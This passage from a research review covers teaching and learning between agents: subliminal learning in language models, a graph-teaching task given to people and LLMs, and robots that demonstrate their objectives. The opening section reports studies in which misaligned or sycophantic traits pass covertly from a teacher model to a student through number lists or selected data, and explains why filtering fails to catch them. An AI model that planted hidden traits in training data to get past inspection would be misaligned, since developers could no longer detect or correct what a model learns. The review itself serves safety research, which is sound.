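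Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Remove any output that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
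4. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

Students often came to favour their teacher's animal, although a few animals became less popular. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, and one of the three models tested, Ministral, showed almost none.

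More dangerous traits can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on number sequences from a teacher instructed to be malicious. After training, 29.5% of the student's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, up from none before.

### Why a rational interpreter would not learn this

Learners in rational-teaching models reason by Bayes' rule, so a list of numbers should change their beliefs about owls only if an owl lover is more likely than someone else to write it. Nothing in the meaning of the numbers suggests that an owl lover would be. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda lover's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

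The lists do contain evidence, but finding it requires the teacher's own probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data and under mild conditions, the instruction that makes the teacher's outputs most probable is the one it received. When they searched for that instruction using a copy of the same model, the instruction they recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. When they instead had GPT-5.4-mini propose instructions, showing it examples of the data and the scores of its earlier proposals, it never named the animal in 20 attempts.

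But even an observer who worked out the instruction would conclude only that the teacher loves owls, and would have no reason to start loving them itself. The fine-tuned student acquires the preference because training rewards it for producing the teacher's outputs, whether or not it can infer anything from them.

### The student usually has to start as the same model

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

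Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J and so lacks this tendency.

This reasoning covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether it holds over a full training run, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, although it had not been trained on any.

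The overlap between imitating the teacher and learning the digits was tiny at each step, but it was positive 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of the digits, no better than chance.

In the animal experiments, the teacher's weights don't change, because the trait comes from an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction works much like adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, the trait hardly spread. They could also predict which animal traits would spread, because those whose vector had no effect on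 the original model didn't pass to students.

Different models represent the same concept with different internal activity, so a vector that leaves traces in one model's numbers means little to another. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. They even selected, for each student, the 10,000 sequences out of 40,000 that it associated most strongly with the teacher's trait. The students then named the owl as their favourite animal this often:

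| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Before training, Qwen and Llama each named the owl about 1% of the time. Whenever the teacher and student were different models, fewer than 1% of the answers were malicious.

Sharing a starting model isn't always enough for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open models the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the instructions used in training,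 but only 13% of the time without them.

"Artifact" is too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public, and the digit network learned without LoRA. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from data that had no visible effect on the student, then produced the effect in such students by changing the training method. A trait that fails to spread under one training method may therefore spread under another.

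Using a different student model does not always prevent the problem either. Hu and colleagues report that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of just continuing number lists. They also hid traits in genuine data by keeping only the examples that a model with the trait would favour. The selected data made students sycophantic or misaligned, and the method worked on different models too.

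A classical teacher can convey a threshold with two examples, while the animal experiments typically use 10,000. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), each sample is so noisy that only fresh data, not further training on the same examples, can average out the noise.

Removing suspicious content from the data is a weak defence, because inspectors look for meaning and the student can pick up a trait without it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a hidden trait can survive faithful paraphrasing, and can even spread through text that contradicts it. Liu and colleagues instead monitor the student during training and penalise any movement towards the trait. This cut the Qwen student's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task, but developers have to know in advance which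 trait to look for.

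## Working out what a learner does not know: the graph-teaching task

Teaching people what they already know wastes a lesson. Kamalaruban and colleagues' driving teacher avoided this by constantly testing its learner, which few human pupils would tolerate. But a learner's ordinary attempts at a task can also reveal what they don't know, and a teacher who can interpret those attempts may need far fewer tests.

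The method is the same inverse planning that recovers goals, except that the observer takes the reward R as given and treats the learner's knowledge k as the unknown:

P(k | path, R) ∝ P(path | k, R) P(k)

To calculate P(path | k, R), the observer plans the task as someone with knowledge k would, using any false beliefs that person has about what each action does.

*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that infers beliefs and desires together. People watched an animated student look for lunch on a campus where a building hid one of two parking spots for food trucks. In one scene the student walked past a Korean truck, looked behind the building, saw a Lebanese truck and went back to the Korean one. Viewers inferred that the student had wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and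 had thought it might be behind the building. The model's inferences about the student's desires and beliefs closely matched the viewers'.

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015) applied the idea to education in *Inferring Learners' Knowledge From Their Actions*. Given a learner's goal, their program could infer the learner's misconceptions about the effects of actions roughly as accurately as human observers. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred a user's mistaken model of how a system responds to the controls. In a study with 12 people, allowing for such mistakes made estimates of each person's goal more accurate.

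### When a false belief looks like a preference

Suppose a driver can take a tunnel or a coast road. The tunnel takes 10 minutes when it is clear and 30 when it is jammed, and the coast road always takes 18. The driver thinks the tunnel is jammed with probability p, and dislikes tunnels as much as d extra minutes on the road. To this driver, the tunnel therefore costs 10 + 20p + d minutes. If the driver follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 per minute and takes the tunnel on 12% of trips, it must seem two minutes worse than the coast road, so

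20p + d = 10

This is one equation with two unknowns. Here are three drivers who satisfy it, when the tunnel is really jammed on 10% of days:

| Believed chance of a jam | Dislike of tunnels | Takes the tunnel now | Takes it after learning the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 12% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 4 minutes | 12% | 88% |
| 10% | 8 minutes | 12% | 12% |

An observer could watch these drivers for years and not be able to tell them apart. But a traffic report would greatly improve the first driver's commute and wouldn't help the third, who already knows the traffic conditions and prefers the coast.

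This problem grows with the size of the task. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 free numbers, two for each state. A full set of beliefs about where each action leads contains 270, not counting the reward.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the methods economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, researchers can separate beliefs from preferences only by adding something that the behaviour doesn't contain:

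- **A known reward.** In professional tennis, researchers can reasonably assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then recover what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. For the driver, knowing that d = 0 implies that p = 0.5.
- **Known beliefs.** Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For the driver, this gives p = 0.1 and d = 8. In a longer task, this still leaves the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate described.
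- **A second environment.** As with the retimed traffic lights, this can narrow down the reward, but only if the observer knows what the agent believes in both places.

Some IRL methods learn directly from recorded transitions instead of building a model of the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. Such a method would attribute an eight-minute dislike of tunnels to the first driver.

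This kind of mistake has distorted a real analysis. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study of how many restaurants McDonald's and Burger King opened in the UK. Aguirregabiria and Magesan, who did the study, found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they assumed unbiased beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition.

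Paying people for accurate answers is one way to fix the reward, but it isn't always enough. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that choices reveal beliefs only if a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. A driver offered a bet on the tunnel being jammed may accept because a jam seems likely, or because the money would be especially welcome on a bad morning. Tsakas's method adds a single observation that shows whether the stated belief differs from the real one, and in which direction, without trying to measure the real belief exactly.

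The familiar ambiguity between β and the size of the reward matters less here. The same ambiguity arises in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a study of choices by people and ChatGPT, but researchers can still recover the subjects' beliefs if they observe enough choices.

### Adaptive teachers before the graph task

Some teaching systems have to infer a learner's goal and limitations at the same time. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher that watches a simulated learner in a simple grid and infers the learner's goal and how far the learner can see. Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's goals and beliefs, which the Bayesian version does by inverse planning. The inference can be ambiguous here too, because a learner that walks past an object may not need it or may not have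 seen it.

The teacher then chooses a demonstration for a more complicated grid. It steers the learner through the new grid, so the learner sees the surroundings through its own limited field of view, and then the learner starts again alone. The teacher picks the demonstration d with the highest expected value of

u(d, learner) = learner's reward after seeing d − cost of showing d

Longer demonstrations carry a larger penalty. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and a full tour, which would help any learner, has a penalty of 0.3. A short tour has a penalty of only 0.1 but helps only learners with good eyesight. The full tour is then worth 0.7 and the short one q − 0.1, where q is the probability that the learner sees well, so the teacher should give the short tour only if q is above 0.8. A teacher who couldn't observe the learner would often have to give the full tour in case the learner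 sees poorly.

In Grislain and colleagues' simulations, learners did better with these teachers than with ones that ignored differences between learners. The advantage grew when the teacher started with a more accurate model or watched the learner for longer. Because these teachers were designed to reason about the learner, the simulations show what such reasoning can achieve but not whether people reason this way.

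### One path, one lesson

In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) studied how people teach, using a task in which the reward is known. The environment is a graph, a set of locations (nodes) joined by one-way connections (edges). Each node is worth some number of points. A learner starts at the top and moves down from node to node until it reaches an end, collecting points on the way. It knows only some of the edges and takes the best path it knows.

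The teacher sees the whole graph, the points, and the path the learner took, but does not know which edges the learner knows. The teacher can then reveal one edge, and should choose the one that would most improve the learner's next attempt.

The ideal teacher in this task, called the Bayes-optimal teacher, uses inverse planning to find the probability of each set of edges T that the learner might know. It then scores each edge x by the expected improvement:

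U(x; path) = Σ_T P(T | path) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)]

V(T) is the number of points on the best path available to a learner who knows the edges in T.

In an example graph with five edges, the start S leads to A (1 point) and B (2 points). A leads to C (2 points) and D (4 points), and B leads only to E (5 points). The three complete paths are worth 3, 5 and 7 points. The learner takes the worst of them, from S to A to C.

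The learner can't know the edge A→D, or it would have scored 5. Nor can it know both S→B and B→E, or it would have scored 7. That leaves three possibilities, which are equally likely if every set of known edges was equally likely beforehand:

| Edge revealed | Gain if the learner knows neither B edge | Gain if it knows only S→B | Gain if it knows only B→E | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
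| S→B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| B→E | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

The teacher should reveal A→D, although it leads to a worse path than the other two edges do. It is the only edge that the learner certainly does not know, and the only one sure to help without a second lesson.

A simpler teacher might use the reward heuristic, which adds up the points at the two ends of each edge and picks the edge with the highest total. B→E scores 7 and A→D scores 5, so this teacher reveals B→E, which is useless two times out of three. The teacher doesn't need to think about the learner to apply this rule, and would give the same advice whatever path the learner had taken.

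A third kind of teacher does only half of the inference about the learner. It keeps every set of edges that makes the observed path possible, whether or not the learner would have chosen that path. In this graph it keeps eight sets instead of three, and A→D, S→B and B→E all have an expected gain of 0.75. The whole advantage of A→D therefore comes from assuming that the learner chose the best path it knew.

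To infer which strategy a real teacher uses, the researchers assume the teacher chooses edges by the Boltzmann rule, with each model's scores in place of action values. In the small graph, a Bayes-optimal teacher would reveal A→D 44% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 5. The researchers fit β to each teacher's choices and compare the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The models also include teachers who ignore the learner and score each edge by how good the paths through it are.

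The teaching score for each choice is that choice's expected gain divided by the largest expected gain available. Revealing B→E would score 67%. The score measures agreement with the Bayes-optimal teacher rather than learning, because expected gain is calculated with the formula that teacher uses. The learner is also a program that plans perfectly with the edges it knows, as the formula assumes. The task can therefore show how someone teaches, but not whether the lesson would help a real learner.

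If a real learner used the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to choose among the complete paths it knew, there would be an 11% chance that it already knew A→D and had made a mistake. If it disliked D for a reason the points didn't capture, revealing the edge might not help. The formula also assumes that knowing one edge is independent of knowing another, whereas a person who has never visited B probably knows neither of the edges that involve it.

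### How people choose what to teach

In the 2024 work, people mixed reasoning about the particular learner with general rules, and the most effective teachers did reason about the learner. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) then reported three fuller experiments. "Mentalizing" means reasoning about what is in someone else's mind.

In the first, people taught 40 learners, using 20 graphs and their mirror images. Their teaching strategies clearly differed. Some people's choices fitted the Bayes-optimal teacher, while others' fitted simpler rules such as the reward heuristic. Average teaching scores also formed two clusters, and the people who reasoned about the learner were in the higher one. A model of the average teacher would therefore describe few of these people well, as with Milli and Dragan's demonstrators.

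In the second experiment, people adapted their strategy to the environment. On some graphs the reward heuristic picks the same edge as the Bayes-optimal teacher, so a teacher can skip the harder reasoning and do just as well, but on others it picks a much worse edge. People who had practised on graphs where the heuristic worked relied on it more, and later did worse on graphs where it failed. They received no feedback on their teaching, so they weren't simply repeating choices that had earned them points.

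In the third experiment, two groups did an extra exercise before each practice lesson. One group marked three edges that the learner probably didn't know, and the other marked three edges connected to the nodes with the most points. A third group taught without either exercise. Everyone then taught on graphs where the reward heuristic fails, this time with no exercise.

Marking unknown edges improved people's teaching, and the benefit persisted after the exercise stopped. Marking valuable edges pushed people towards the reward heuristic and could make their teaching worse. With either exercise, the kind of graph people had practised on no longer affected their teaching.

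The learner's path was already on the screen, so the exercise gave people no new information. It evidently made them use the information they had. This fits the researchers' explanation that people often avoid reasoning about a learner because it takes effort, not because they can't do it. But the final test came straight after practice and used the same kind of task, so "persisted" doesn't mean that these people became better teachers in general.

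### Language models in the teacher's place

Many of the same researchers then gave the graphs to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and reported the results in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* The models received the human participants' instructions as text, with the graph written out as a list of edges. The researchers ran most models 30 to 40 times and counted each run as one teacher.

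Most language models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, which was also usually the best-fitting model of their choices. They also tended to score lower on the same graphs as people did. Seven models' average scores on the 20 graphs correlated with people's at between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation. GPT-4o was closest to people in its average score and in how much its runs varied.

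Few models split into two clusters as people had. The researchers suggest that language models don't experience the mental effort that leads people to take short cuts, and predict that strict limits on how much text a model may produce would push it towards simpler rules. But some of the models' extra consistency may arise because 30 runs of one model, unlike 30 people, share the same weights. The runs differ mainly in the order of the graphs and in random variation, which the researchers reduced for several models by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

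A good fit also doesn't show that a model represents what the learner knows. The best edge often has features that a model could use to find it without inverse planning. In the small graph, a teacher could find A→D by looking for the best change to the last step of the learner's path. The first example of good advice in the instructions demonstrates this short cut by replacing the last step with one that leads to a more valuable node. The researchers propose testing models on graphs designed so that such short cuts fail, and with learners that don't plan optimally.

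They also repeated the experiment with the two exercises, which the models did correctly. When asked for edges the learner probably didn't know, the models tended to pick the ones most likely to be missing according to the Bayes-optimal teacher. But the exercises didn't reliably improve their teaching on the final graphs, and several models did worse than with no exercise. The exercise about valuable edges hurt performance most. Some models taught worse even during practice, when they had listed the missing edges immediately before choosing one to reveal.

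Part of the explanation may be that most models were already scoring close to the maximum, but that doesn't explain why some got worse. The researchers suggest that the models treated the exercise as a separate instruction and didn't use the answer when they chose what to teach.

The prompts may also have contributed. For both exercises, the worked examples meant to teach careful inference from a learner's path include a learner who travels from node 4 to node 6, although the listed graph has no such edge. One explanation then uses this impossible step as evidence of what the learner knows. The models still succeeded at the exercises, which suggests that the error didn't confuse them badly.

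## Robots that show people their objectives

In the graph task, everyone could see what each node was worth, and the teacher had to work out what the learner knew. A robot that explains its own behaviour has to teach people its reward. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car values a wide gap more than speed will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reversed the usual roles in IRL to prepare passengers for such moments. The car knows its reward, and the passenger has to infer it from how the car drives.

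### Choosing which driving scenes to show

An empty road teaches a passenger almost nothing, because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same way on it. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 motorway scenes, each with three lanes and one other vehicle. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, changes from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They assumed that passengers know these features but not their weights, θ. The car picks the scene that most increases

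P(θ* | scenes shown so far)

where θ* is the true set of weights. It then adds further scenes in the same way, up to a limit of ten, and stops early if no scene would help.

To calculate this probability, the car needs a model of how the passenger learns. An exact IRL learner rules out any weights that don't make the path shown optimal. The car needs to show such a learner only one scene, because it can find one in which every wrong candidate set of weights would produce an at least slightly different path.

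People are unlikely to notice slight differences between paths, so Huang and colleagues tried two softer rules. A "deterministic" passenger rules out a candidate only if its best path is more than a fixed distance from the path shown. A "probabilistic" passenger multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the candidate's best path and the path shown, and so never rules any candidate out.

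Suppose three candidates start out equally likely. If the deterministic passenger's limit is 2 metres and λ is 0.1 per metre, one scene leaves these beliefs:

| Candidate's average distance from the path shown | Exact | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres (the true reward) | 100% | 50% | 47% |
| 0.5 metres | 0% | 50% | 45% |
| 18 metres | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Under the exact model, the car would end the lesson here, but under the other two it should look for a scene that distinguishes the first two candidates.

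Huang and colleagues measured distance in three ways: by the physical gap between the paths, by the difference in their reward under the candidate weights, and by whether the paths followed the same strategy, such as merging in front. When distance is measured by reward, the probabilistic rule is the maximum-entropy model from the taxi study, except that the noise comes from the observer instead of the driver. The two rules give the same result when distance depends only on strategy, so there are five approximate models instead of six. Huang and colleagues set the limits and λ so that lessons would contain several useful scenes, without fitting them to how people learn.

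### What people learned from the scenes

The study tested the exact model and the five approximate ones on 191 people, 161 of whom passed an attention check. After watching the chosen scenes, each person saw six new ones and picked which of four paths the car would take in each. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and confidence in a wrong answer counted against them.

Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. The deterministic model based on physical distance did significantly better (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues picked it for this comparison because it had scored best of the five, which makes a low p-value more likely by chance. Longer lessons were no better than short ones (the correlation between number of scenes and performance was r = 0.03).

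Another 33 people watched eight random scenes. The best model did not do significantly better than the random scenes (p = 0.23), and the single scene chosen for an exact learner seemed worse than random ones.

People who had seen the car use one strategy but not its opposite tended to assume that it would always use the one they had seen. For example, someone who had only seen it merge in front of other vehicles would expect it never to merge behind them. These people did worse on the strategy they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither. An ideal IRL learner would treat a merge as evidence about a trade-off, and so would recognise that the car might choose differently if the gap were smaller, but people seem to have treated it as a habit. They may also have assumed that the scenes showed everything the car might do, much as Shafto and colleagues' learners inferred too narrow a range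 from lines they thought a teacher had picked.

Huang and colleagues therefore added scenes until the car had shown every strategy, and recruited 63 more people. Scenes chosen using the best model now outperformed random ones (p = 0.049), though they note that this p-value isn't corrected for multiple comparisons. Random scenes that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.16). The test also favoured coverage, because it included one scene for each of the six main strategies. The study gives a good reason to show both sides of a trade-off, but only weak evidence for any particular model of how people infer rewards.

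### People who copy instead of inferring a reward

A passenger could also predict the car's behaviour without thinking about its reward, by remembering what it did in a similar scene. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of learner using policy summaries, which are small selections of an agent's actions meant to help people predict the rest. Lage and colleagues built some summaries for a maximum-entropy IRL learner, using Brown and Niekum's set-cover method, and others for an imitator that predicts the action taken in the most similar situations.

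They then gave each kind of summary to both simulated learners and to 147 people. One task was a grid of coloured squares. The other was a simulated HIV clinic, in which an agent chose among four combinations of two drugs based on six blood measurements. Each person predicted nine actions, and the average accuracy was:

| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL learner | People |
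|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | IRL | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | IRL | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would score 25% in the clinic and 20% on the grid. In the simulations, accuracy was very low with the wrong summary. But Lage and colleagues chose summaries and questions that would show a clear mismatch. Across all the situations outside the summary, one mismatched pair in the HIV task still got 76% right.

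In the clinic, 78% of people described imitating, for example by looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described inferring what the agent wanted. People did significantly better with the summary built for imitators (p < 0.001). This makes sense, because inferring a reward only helps with prediction if one can also work out what each action will lead to, and few people know how a drug will change six blood measurements.

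On the grid, where the effects of moving are obvious, 27% of participants described reasoning about rewards and 15% described imitating, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who reasoned about rewards were 66% accurate, compared with 27% for imitators. But the type of summary made no difference, even for those who reasoned about rewards. With the wrong summary, the simulated IRL learner did almost no better than guessing, so people must have used the examples in ways it could not.

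In a later study, *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) built a simulated car that drove well except in the leftmost lane. People watched a summary made of five recordings of the car, then judged in which of two paused scenes they would take over the controls. The study scored each summary by how accurately a program could learn to copy the car from it. The 160 participants judged better after high-scoring summaries than after low-scoring ones (p = 0.02). The study didn't test summaries built for IRL, so it doesn't show that imitation is a better model of drivers than IRL. In a pilot, people who saw a collision in the recordings tended to associate the car with collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes. Neither an ideal imitator nor an ideal IRL learner would give one dramatic event so much weight.

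### Making demonstrations easier to follow

Even people who infer rewards may struggle with a lesson designed for a computer. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from set-cover demonstrations and adjusted them for human learners. In one of their three tasks, a delivery robot avoids mud if the detour is short enough. In another, a robot can pick up a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each later step. People knew which features affected the reward, but had to infer the weights and then predict the robot's path in new scenes.

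Lee and colleagues measured how informative a demonstration is by how far it narrows the range of possible reward weights. They gave 54 people two or three demonstrations with low, medium or maximum information. More information did not help. The groups predicted 67%, 65% and 61% of paths correctly, and the differences were not statistically significant. People also tended to rate the maximum-information demonstrations as the least informative.

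In a second study, Lee and colleagues showed 108 people five demonstrations each to test scaffolding, which here meant starting with easy demonstrations and working up to hard ones. Scaffolding had no overall effect (p = 0.98), and showing the same demonstrations in reverse order worked about as well. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations got 46% right, while those given scaffolded lessons got 34%. Lee and colleagues suggest that some people were imitating, which would explain why they did best on tests that resembled what they had seen.

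Changing how the scenes looked was more successful. The algorithm favoured uncluttered scenes and made each one similar to the last, so that people could see, for example, how one extra patch of mud changed the route. People who saw these scenes got 45% of the hardest tests right, compared with 31% for a comparison group, but did no better on easier tests. Lee and colleagues had deliberately shown the comparison group cluttered, dissimilar scenes, so the improvement over an ordinary selection would probably be smaller.

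### Adapting to what the learner expects

How much a demonstration teaches depends on what the learner expected the robot to do. Suppose crossing a patch of mud is as bad for the delivery robot as taking three extra steps. If it takes a two-step detour round the mud, a person learns that crossing is at least as bad as two extra steps. They might now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. Seeing the robot drive through the mud when the detour would take four steps would correct this.

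Standard IRL misses this because it compares the robot's path with alternatives that change one action and then return to the robot's own policy. Some of these would make no sense to a person, such as starting round the mud and then turning back through it. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) instead sampled rewards that the learner might currently believe in and calculated what the robot would do under each. The robot then showed whichever demonstration would rule out most of the remaining possibilities.

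Lee and colleagues tested this on 216 people. On hard tests, accuracy was 44% with the new method and 37% with the old one; on easy tests, it was 83% and 90%. The overall difference was not significant. Introducing a few features at a time, a different form of scaffolding, also had no significant effect. All the lessons would have left an ideal IRL learner equally uncertain about the reward. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first demonstrations contradicted people's expectations too strongly.

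The robot was still guessing what people believed. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, had it check. Their robot represents the learner's beliefs as a cloud of possible reward weights, which it updates after every demonstration and test. Contradictory evidence makes a belief less likely without eliminating it, so the robot can recover if it overestimated what someone had learned. The lesson goes as follows:

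1. The robot demonstrates a few related facts about its reward, such as a lower and an upper limit on how bad mud is.
2. The learner predicts its path in a new scene.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct path, gives a demonstration aimed at the mistake, and sets another test.
4. If the learner is wrong again, the robot continues with tests and corrections until the learner succeeds, then moves on.

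Lee and colleagues compared this full method with a fixed series of demonstrations and with a version that gave tests and corrections but no remedial lessons. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. They measured each answer by its regret, the reward lost compared with the robot's real path. Among the 204 people they analysed, average regret was 0.42 after fixed demonstrations, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full method. Only the difference between the full method and fixed demonstrations was significant (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder skateboard task. People in the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot, so a robot couldn't rely on asking them whether its lesson had worked.

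Newer work has changed how people are tested and how their beliefs are modelled. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked some people to explain their predictions, and others to explain and correct a mistake that earlier learners had often made. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. Both groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse, which Narayan interprets as better retention. But none of the differences between groups was significant, and Narayan estimates that a reliable test would need at least 20 people per group. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025) selects demonstrations by estimating the viewer's beliefs with ValueWalk, a Bayesian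 IRL method.

### How closely people resemble the IRL learner

People's accounts of their own reasoning offer some support for the IRL model. When Lee and colleagues classified participants' comments in the 2021 studies, most resembled reward inference, such as weighing up whether a detour was worthwhile. Of the 25 people whose explanations Narayan collected, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and trade-offs, and only two mainly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot's behaviour better. But this reasoning may not have caused their success, since people who find the task easy may also be better at explaining the trade-offs. Lee and colleagues add that their tutorials, which told participants that the reward was a weighted combination of features, may have encouraged them to reason this way.

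IRL was much better at predicting which tests people would find hard than at predicting which demonstrations would teach them most. IRL predicts that a test will be easy if many different rewards lead to the same path, and hard if only a narrow range does. In the 2021 studies, people got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. This doesn't prove that they were inferring rewards. When a small change in the reward would change the best path, the choice is close, and someone who was only imitating the demonstrations would probably get it wrong too.

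The model is least realistic when people have their own ideas about what the robot's objective includes. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours mattered. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) similarly found that people watching a reinforcement-learning agent may assume goals that it doesn't have. None of the teaching methods above would detect such mistakes, because they consider only different weightings of the features that the researchers chose.

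People therefore seem able to roughly infer a robot's reward if they know which features matter and can foresee the effects of its actions, but otherwise they often just imitate it. The best-supported way for a robot to allow for these limits is to test people and reteach what they got wrong, which reduced errors overall. Showing contrasting strategies and removing visual clutter probably help too, but choosing the most informative demonstrations or ordering them from easy to hard did not help. It is unclear how much of the benefit of testing came from modelling the learner's beliefs, because Lee and colleagues had no comparison group whose remedial lessons were chosen without such a model.

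## Lessons for people chosen with a simulated student

Testing people and reteaching what they missed seems to work, but it is slow, and nobody can try thousands of lessons on the same person. Researchers can instead teach a program that simulates a student, reset it after each lesson, and give people the lesson that worked best. The robots that explained their objectives did this with simulated IRL learners. The method helps only if the program learns and makes mistakes in roughly the way people do.

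### A student with a noisy memory

According to exemplar models of categorisation, people classify something new by comparing it with examples they remember. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used one of these models to design lessons about lines. Each line has a length x between 0 and 1, and the learner has to say whether it belongs to the short category or the long one. The model is

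P(long | x) = (b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

S_long is the total similarity between x and the long lines in memory, where a remembered line at distance d from x contributes e^(−cd). S_short is the same total for short lines. The constant c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and b represents irrelevant memories.

The exponent γ represents memory capacity. On average, the formula gives the same answers as a learner who recalls examples one at a time, recalling those similar to the new item more often, and stops once the evidence for one category is γ steps ahead. If γ is low, the learner stops early, and a few misleading memories can decide the answer.

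Patil and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment with people and got a γ of about 4.8. They also defined a high-capacity learner with a γ ten times as large. For each learner, they searched for the 20 training lines that would lead to the fewest errors on 60 evenly spaced test lines. The categories overlapped, so even a perfect judge would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

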